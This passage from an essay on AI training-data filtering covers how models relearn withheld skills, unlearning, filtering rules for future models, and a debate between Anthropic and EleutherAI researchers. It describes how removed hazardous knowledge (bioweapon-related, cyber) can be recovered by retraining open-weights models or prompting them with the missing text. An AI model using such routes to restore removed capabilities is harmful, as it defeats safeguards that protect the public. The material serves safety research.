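Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models only on games in which nobody ever gives check, about 9% of all games. They then tested these models on the first check in ordinary games. The legal reply the models ranked highest matched the player's move in 65 to 68% of cases, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. A random legal reply would match 29% of the time.

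The filtered models had not fully learned that they must get out of check. They put only about half of their probability on legal moves, compared with 85 to 91% for ordinary models. With a simple program that lists the legal moves, the filtered models would choose nearly as well as the ordinary ones. A developer who tested them without this program would greatly overestimate how much the filter had removed.

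Larger models learned more from the same kind of games. In one test, two positions offered the same two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78%. A model that ignored the board would always fail this test because it would prefer the same move in both positions. Ordinary models passed in 93 to 97% of pairs.

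The models could learn this much because games without a check still follow the rule that a player may not leave the king open to capture. Players never move the king onto an attacked square or move away a piece that shields the king. When Marosi and Antal withheld corrections for such positions as well, the estimated corpus support for replies to check fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they withheld random groups of positions.

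However, the models did not seem to have formed the general rule. Marosi and Antal trained one of them on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% at such checks, but fell from 39% to 35% where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on ordinary moves produced the same fall. A person who understood why one must answer a knight's check would know to answer any other check. The model had perhaps learned habits that happen to agree with the rule, which is a limited kind of derivation.

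The result was very different for molecules. SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of characters. To fit a ring on a line, it cuts the ring at one bond and puts the same digit after the two atoms on either side of the cut, so benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, becomes c1ccccc1. A model whose predictions of the second digit were never corrected in training gave the right digit a probability of 0.04% and usually predicted another atom instead, even though the second digits were still in its training text.

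By convention, a ring closes with the digit that opened it, and apparently very little else in the strings teaches a model to write that digit. Even so, when the corrections returned, the probability of the right digit reached 36% after two training updates, which covered about 65,000 characters. The model was probably already tracking the open rings, because this helps it predict other characters. A model that scores close to zero can therefore need very little more training to learn the skill.

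### The cost of relearning

The chess models also relearned quickly. When corrections returned at the most advanced stage of each training run, Marosi and Antal's models needed between 0.10% and 0.78% of the tokens needed to learn from scratch. The share is between 3.1% and 7.5% if we include the preparatory steps needed to restart training, which had no corrections for replies to check.

A more advanced model might learn anything faster, so they also tried a scrambled rule. It replaced each reply to check with a different move, always making the same substitution. From scratch, the scrambled rule took about as many tokens to learn as the real one. After general training it took between 2.4 and 16 times as many. For models with 9.7 million parameters, their results give roughly these costs:

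| Tokens of general training before the rule appears | Real rule, share of cost from scratch | Scrambled rule, share of cost from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 24% | 38% |
| 145 million | 11% | 27% |
| 619 million | 0.8% | 10% |

So general progress made even a meaningless rule easier to learn, but it helped far more with a rule that fits the rest of chess.

The two largest models, each with 7 billion parameters, were trained on web text with the corrections for countries' capitals withheld. When the corrections were restored at the end of training, the models needed 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens it would take to learn the capitals from scratch. Two stages earlier, they needed 15% and 22%. From still earlier stages, they did not learn the capitals within the token limit, which was over a third of the number needed from scratch. A scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens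 to learn as the real one at the end of training, but only 1.3 times as many from scratch.

The text still named Canberra as the capital, and the model read it there every time, so the result does not show that a model could work out Canberra's status from embassy addresses. The test with Rust is closer to real filtering, because Marosi and Antal removed documents until only 3% of the Rust text remained. The filtered model correctly predicted words and symbols specific to Rust 52% of the time, against 76% for an unfiltered model. Once the missing documents were restored, it made up half of the difference with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

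That figure is somewhat too favorable to the filtered model, because it leaves out about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter had missed and the model had already read. If we count those, the filtered model had used 28% as much Rust text as the unfiltered model.

Its ability to write working programs returned much more slowly. When the documents came back, 18% of its attempts at short Rust functions compiled, meaning they were valid code, against 45% for the unfiltered model. The figure was only 20% after 126 million tokens of ordinary text, more than ten times what the model had needed to close half of the gap in predictions, and 37% after 500 million. Many experiments on relearning measure only prediction error, so they may make regaining a useful skill look easier than it is.

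Marosi and Antal also compared withholding a skill from the start with removing it later. They took chess models that could answer checks and weakened the skill, either by unlearning or by further training without corrections for replies to check. Models that had never received these corrections started from the same level as the weakened models but needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target level. Some of the models weakened by unlearning regained the skill within 12 steps of training that contained no such corrections.

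A low score on a withheld skill is a poor guide to how much data a model would need to acquire it. When Marosi and Antal used the score to guess which of two models scoring near the bottom would relearn with less data, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Their own predictor, which uses background loss and a comparison model trained with the skill, was right 85% of the time.

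### Training against the missing text

Developers can also use the text they remove. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then after every 50 steps of ordinary training added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

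| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

With filtering alone, the number of tokens needed for relearning hardly changed as the models grew. But the larger models had trained on far more text, so those tokens as a share of the original training text fell about tenfold, much as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Suppression made relearning harder at every size, and its advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. It also made the models somewhat worse at biology, though the decline was smaller than in medicine.

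Glarou and Jaggi note that these amounts are small. At the largest size, 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, or about twenty books. The figure for filtering alone is about one book, which could not contain all the medicine that the filter removed. The fine-tuned model is probably learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers faster than it is learning medicine. The unfiltered model did not get this fine-tuning, so its performance is easy to match.

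On medical exam questions, the advantage of suppression was less lasting. By the end of fine-tuning, the suppressed models did about as well as models with token-level filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi did not test whether suppression would stop a model from deriving medicine from biology by writing out its reasoning. Suppression might do this if it damages the knowledge that such reasoning uses, but the model would then lose useful biology too.

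### Mathematics

The experiments with filtered data all use fairly small models. To see how far the boundary moves for the most capable models, we can look at mathematics, where a reasoner needs no observations and the premises stay the same from year to year.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that could take a specialist days or weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

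The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second was on the 43 in a corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if errors had made that share of the original Tier 4 unsolvable, a perfect model would still have scored 58% in 2025, so most of the rise must be real.

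The answers to these problems were always derivable in principle, and within about fourteen months nearly all of them became derivable in practice for at least one model. Newer models usually have a larger B, a larger K and better reasoning, so the scores do not show how much each contributed to the change. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has had access to many of the problems, although Epoch AI withheld some.

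Benchmark problems have known answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results that it presented as new (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the release included 722 manuscripts, among them a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

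Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms, and people only have to check that it matches the paper's claim. For the other manuscripts, people have to check the proofs themselves. When OpenAI published the manuscripts, it warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and The Next Web noted that the Hodge proof had not followed the standard procedure.

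Even if every manuscript is correct, we cannot work out p or B from the collection without also knowing how many problems the model attempted and how much computing it used. Mathematics also suits this kind of progress unusually well, because automatic checking lets a model make many attempts and keep the ones that work.

### What more capable models still need

More capable models mostly relax the limits on B and K. They can find shorter methods, as some of the new proofs may show, and make better use of related text, as the larger chess models did with games that had no checks. They also need smaller hints. If relearning a withheld skill takes a hundredth of the data it once did, a few pages in a prompt might eventually replace a training set, though the experiments with returned data do not test this directly.

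If a computation requires a minimum number of steps, as Rule 30 may, a better reasoner can't do it in fewer. But few facts that a developer might want to filter have a proven minimum.

Better models also cannot derive arbitrary facts without evidence. The chess models had about 1,970 possible outputs. Specifying a random scramble of that many labels takes about 19,000 bits, and ordinary chess contains none of them. A single example can supply at most about 11 bits, so no learner could be sure of the whole scrambled rule from fewer than about 1,700 examples. The advanced models learned the rule faster than the beginners because they made better use of each example. Even better models could come closer to that minimum.

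The same holds for facts that depend on experiment. A more capable model can choose more informative experiments and may need fewer of them. It might have designed the trial of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome with fewer patients or a better measure of their symptoms. But someone would still have had to give patients the oil, wait several weeks and expose the patients' hands to cold.

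## Could a filtering rule hold for models that do not exist yet?

A filter built for one model can be reused for a later one. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI had screened the model's training data with filters from GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). A developer who reuses a filter assumes that whatever was worth deleting for the old model is still worth deleting for the new one.

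That assumption is safer under some filtering rules than others. A rule can take derivability into account in at least four ways, and researchers have published only some of them.

| Rule | What the developer deletes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Premise removal | The fact, and enough supporting facts to block every known derivation | Published, as a way to make a trained model forget |
| Reference test | Facts that a named model fails to derive with fixed tools and a fixed budget | Hypothetical, for comparison |
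| Difference test | Text whose removal makes a model measurably worse at the hazardous subject | Published as an experiment, hypothetical as a rule |
| Observed facts only | Facts that someone had to measure or that history happened to settle | Hypothetical, for comparison |

### Removing the premises as well

Database designers have been blocking unwanted inferences since the 1970s, a practice called inference control. Suppose a company keeps salaries secret but lets its staff look up everyone's grade and the pay for each grade. Anyone can combine the two tables to find Maria's salary, so the designer has to hide one of them. Totals can also reveal her salary. A manager who may see totals only for groups of ten or more can ask for the payroll of Maria's department of 20, then for the payroll of the other 19, and subtract. Some systems record what each user has seen and refuse any query that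 would complete an inference, though two users can still pool their answers.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a similar goal for language models, called deep unlearning. The model has to lose the target fact and enough other facts that nobody could deduce the target from what is left. Such a set of deleted facts is minimal if restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again.

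Suppose the target is that Ben is Ann's brother, and the model also knows five other facts:

1. Carl is Ann's father.
2. Carl is Ben's father.
3. Dora is Ann's mother.
4. Dora is Ben's mother.
5. Carl and Dora are married.

Facts 1 and 2 together imply the target, and so do facts 3 and 4, so the developer has to delete at least one from each pair. Deleting 1 and 3 works because no remaining fact identifies Ann's parents, and deleting 2 and 4 works because none identifies Ben's. But deleting 1 and 4 fails. The model can still infer that Carl is Ann's father from his marriage to her mother, and the fact that he is Ben's father remains. The developer would have to delete fact 5 too. The set {1, 4, 5} is therefore minimal, although it is larger than {1, 3}. If the model has also learned that Ann and Ben each have a sister called Eve, those two facts give it another way to infer the target, and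 the developer has to delete at least one of them as well.

In real models the sets are often larger. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on an invented network of families. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, and forgetting a single fact could mean deleting more than ten others. They then tried four existing unlearning methods on 55 family relationships, one at a time, and measured how much of a minimal set each method removed and how many of the other facts the model kept. No method reached 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the target wrong, did best. When it removed at least 80% of a minimal set from one of the larger models, that model kept 77% of the other facts. Deleting only the target did far less damage to the other facts.

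Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for ways to block derivations while deleting less. They used two models of about 30 billion parameters and facts from the Harry Potter novels. They treat characters as points and facts as lines between them, so a derivation that Ron and Ginny are siblings is a path from Ron to Ginny. Each line has a weight equal to the model's confidence in the fact. The program then finds a minimum cut, the set of lines with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path. Standard algorithms do this quickly, but the general problem, in which derivations need not form paths, can take exponential time with known methods.

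For gradient ascent on Gemma 4 31B, one of the models, a forgetting score of 1 means that every known path to a target contained a fact the model now got wrong.

| Facts unlearned | Forgetting score | Nearby facts answered as before | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| 100 targets | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

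Removing all the support severely damaged this model, and the cut avoided that but left many paths open. On the other model, Qwen3.5 27B, removing everything did much less harm and the cut had a smaller advantage. Forgetting also got harder as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five methods on Qwen, the score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. A developer filtering a whole subject might have thousands of targets. The score depends on whether the model still knows the premises along known paths, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model can work out the target.

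Some of this damage comes from editing a model that has already learned the facts, and a filter would avoid that damage. But a filter would need the same list of premises, and in science the premises are often the most useful facts. To stop a model from working out why a dehydrated patient's pulse races, a developer would have to delete the chapters on blood volume or the heart.

On the other hand, if the developer blocked every deduction, no amount of reasoning would recover the deleted fact, so the rule would hold for models of any capability. But nobody can list every route to a fact, especially when the inference is not a strict deduction. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so the conclusion doesn't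 strictly follow, but a model that reasons well would reach it anyway. If the developer also deleted the fact about the crater, a better model might infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano from its shape or the rocks around it.

### Testing against a reference reasoner

A developer could test whether a particular model finds a derivation, instead of listing derivations. The developer would choose a reference reasoner (a named model with fixed tools and a fixed budget), ask it for the fact many times, and delete the fact only if the model's success rate was below some threshold.

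Let F be the smaller prime factor of a certain 300-digit number. The reference model can write and run programs, but it has no internet access and a budget of $10. Suppose it tries to factor the number through independent random trials, as the elliptic-curve method does. Each trial has a 0.1% chance of finding F, and $10 pays for 100 trials. The chance of success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. This is below the 50% threshold, so F counts as underivable and the developer deletes it.

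Now suppose computing gets cheaper, so that the number of trials $10 buys doubles each year. For the last column of the table, suppose also that models find better methods, which double the chance per trial each year.

| Years after the test | Trials for $10 | Chance of success, same method | Chance of success, improving method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 18% | 33% |
| 2 | 400 | 33% | 80% |
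| 3 | 800 | 55% | over 99% |

F becomes derivable after about 2.8 years if only the price changes, and after about 17 months if the method improves too. A careful developer would therefore retest within 17 months.

Even that may be too late for most facts, because the developer would have to estimate the chance of success from experiments. If the reference model fails 1,000 times in a row, the developer can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below 0.3%. If the chance were 0.3%, and both improvements continued, the verdict would change after about seven months. The developer should retest as soon as a new tool is available, since a model with internet access might find the factor on a website at the first attempt.

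This rule has a practical problem that the arithmetic does not account for. The reference model must not already know F, so the developer has to train a filtered model to find out what to filter. An earlier filtered model could serve as the reference, but it would probably be less capable than the one the developer is about to train.

Retesting also does little for open-weights models, because people can keep their copies and run them with bigger budgets each year. The developer could test with the budget users are likely to have in three years, which here would mean 800 trials. This would account for falling prices but not for better methods.

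The developer also deletes less when the reference model is more capable. If the best model can derive F for $10, F stays in the training data, and much weaker models trained on the same data learn it without having to derive it. A developer who wants to use one filter for several models should therefore test the weakest of them, and accept that the stronger ones will rederive some of what the filter removes.

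### Measuring what the text adds

In the difference test, the developer trains one model with the suspect text and one without it, as Chen and colleagues did, and deletes the text only if including it makes a large enough difference. The developer doesn't have to ask how a model might derive a fact.

A much larger example came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had removed cyberattack-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, so the measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still did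 better than its predecessor, so general progress had more than made up for the missing data. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and they don't separate the effect of filtering the corpus from that of changing the reinforcement learning.

The comparison can mislead when several texts contain the same information. Suppose three pages name Canberra as the capital of Australia. Removing any one of them makes no difference because the other two remain, so a developer who tested each page separately would keep all three. The developer would have to test combinations to be sure of finding such cases, and even 20 groups of documents have more than a million combinations. Removing all the suspect text first and adding groups back one at a time would take fewer tests, though the results would depend on the order.

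Each comparison also requires another training run. Training a model of about 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs roughly $20,000, which many laboratories can afford. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it prohibitively expensive to train separately filtered versions of the largest models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach called GRAM that takes less compute. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a module, which is a small group of extra neurons in every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses its general knowledge to make predictions, but mostly or only the virology module learns from the text. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training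 run gives 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at every size, and the gap between versions with and without the module widened as the models grew. When the team removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM did better than filtering. An ordinary filter lets unlabelled virology data reach the whole model, whereas GRAM's virology module absorbed much of it.

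GRAM was designed to control who can use which knowledge, but switching a module on and off would also make the difference test practical. The result would be rough, because the experiments measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning at length. Anthropic notes that some dangerous abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

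A difference measured today may still not be the same for a later model. A developer could measure it at several model sizes and extrapolate, but this would work only if the larger models don't start deriving things that none of the smaller ones could.

### Removing only what someone had to observe

A developer could also sort facts by how people learned them and delete only those that someone had to measure and those that depend on historical accident. This rule is appealing because extra computing does not produce missing observations, so a smarter model should be no better at recovering the deleted facts.

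The gravitational constant, G, is a good test of a filtering rule. It sets the strength of gravity, and no accepted theory predicts its value, so physicists have to measure it. A student with a modern version of Cavendish's balance can usually get within several per cent, while the best laboratories have measured it to about two parts in 100,000. Deleting the value therefore keeps it only from people who need more precision than they can achieve themselves.

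The model may not even need the balance. If the corpus still gives the acceleration of a falling object at the Earth's surface (g), the Earth's radius (R) and its mass (M), then

G = gR²/M = 9.81 × (6.371 × 10⁶)² / (5.972 × 10²⁴) ≈ 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹

in standard units, which is right to about 0.1%. This works because physicists used G to calculate the Earth's mass in the first place, so the mass preserves the result of the measurement. To keep G out, the developer would have to delete the masses of the Earth, the sun and the planets, and would be back to removing premises.

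Historical accidents that many documents depend on, such as Canberra being the capital, have the same weakness. The rule works much better for Alexa Wilkins's sandwich, because deleting one post might remove every trace of it.

The rule also keeps some facts that nobody could realistically derive. If someone published the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a developer following the rule would leave them in the corpus, because they follow from arithmetic, without any observation. The way the rule sorts facts can also go out of date, as it did for many properties of silver chloride.

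Still, some measurements take expensive equipment, rare materials or years of waiting, and a better model does not change that. The rule could hold for a long time when few other documents use the result of such a measurement.

### Wei and O'Brien on the cost

All four rules raise the question of how much useful science a developer would have to give up. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. He acknowledged the main attraction of filtering, which is that nobody can get information from a model that doesn't have it, even by tricking or stealing the model.

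Wei wrote that removing only very specific information had "relatively small effects", and that broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have helped, but he thought effective filtering would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to work less well as models used tools to do their own research. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Wei didn't rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses.

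Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei had left out important details. Wei had not said how thorough the filter was, how much related knowledge the models lost, whether Anthropic had tried to restore it with safe data, or what the tests were. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run the broad version or extrapolated from simpler experiments. In O'Brien's own work, replacing the deleted documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

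His questions are fair, because Wei gave no figures that others could check. But the two sets of results may not conflict. O'Brien's models were fairly small, and he tested them mainly on what they knew. Wei was concerned with much more capable models that can look things up and reason at length, and a narrow filter could plausibly have less effect on them.

O'Brien also proposed a way to reduce the cost. A developer would train one model on filtered text and give it to more than 99% of users. The developer would then train a copy further on the deleted text and offer it only to registered specialists such as biologists. The two versions would share most of their training, so Anthropic's objection about the expense of separate models does not fully apply.

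Roland and colleagues tried something similar in the GRAM experiments. They trained a filtered model and then added each sensitive subject through a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA. On the restored subjects, this did slightly better than training a separately filtered model that had kept the subject, although performance fell when they switched on all four sets at once. But they measured only prediction, and in Marosi and Antal's test with Rust, the ability to write working programs returned far more slowly than the ability to predict them. Specialists might therefore get a worse model than they would have without the filter.

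The proposal also depends on most users not needing advanced biology. O'Brien thought knowledge up to the first year of a doctorate might be enough for them. That limit would probably suit most people, but it could be a serious loss for a small laboratory or a scientist in another field who had not registered.

### Is it worth filtering a fact that a model can derive?

Filtering out a derivable fact is pointless when the derivation is short, as it is for the dehydrated patient's racing pulse. The developer pays for the filter, and the model works out the fact anyway.

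When a derivation is long or unreliable, deleting the fact can still delay models from recovering it. In the factoring example, deletion would keep the success rate below 50% for between 17 months and nearly three years. Larger models may also lose more capability from a filter, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found for medicine. But the delay is useful only if someone uses it to prepare other defences.

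In autumn 2026 O'Brien worried that his earlier work had made filtering look too promising. He now thinks that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, because users of open-weights models can retrain them or put the missing text in a prompt. He wants developers to invest in training methods that make models resist this. Although he had questioned Wei's evidence, he now shares some of Wei's pessimism about the long run.

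Filtering has another use when the developer runs the model on its own computers. A reader of Roland and colleagues' work asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models could derive it again. Someone answered that it would, partly because a model might first have to take in millions of tokens of virology, and the developer could notice this and intervene. This requires someone to watch the user, as does a database that refuses the last query needed for an inference, and nobody can do that when the model runs on the user's own machine.

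Deletion probably deters less able users more than experts. A virologist or a chemist knows which question to ask, can supply a missing hint and can often recognise a wrong answer. A novice might receive a confidently worded argument that water boils below −60 °C and not notice the error. Novices also tend to lack the tacit skill to use a correct answer. But a more capable model can suggest the right question and check more of its own reasoning, so this protection weakens too. It should last longest for facts that take an expensive experiment to check.
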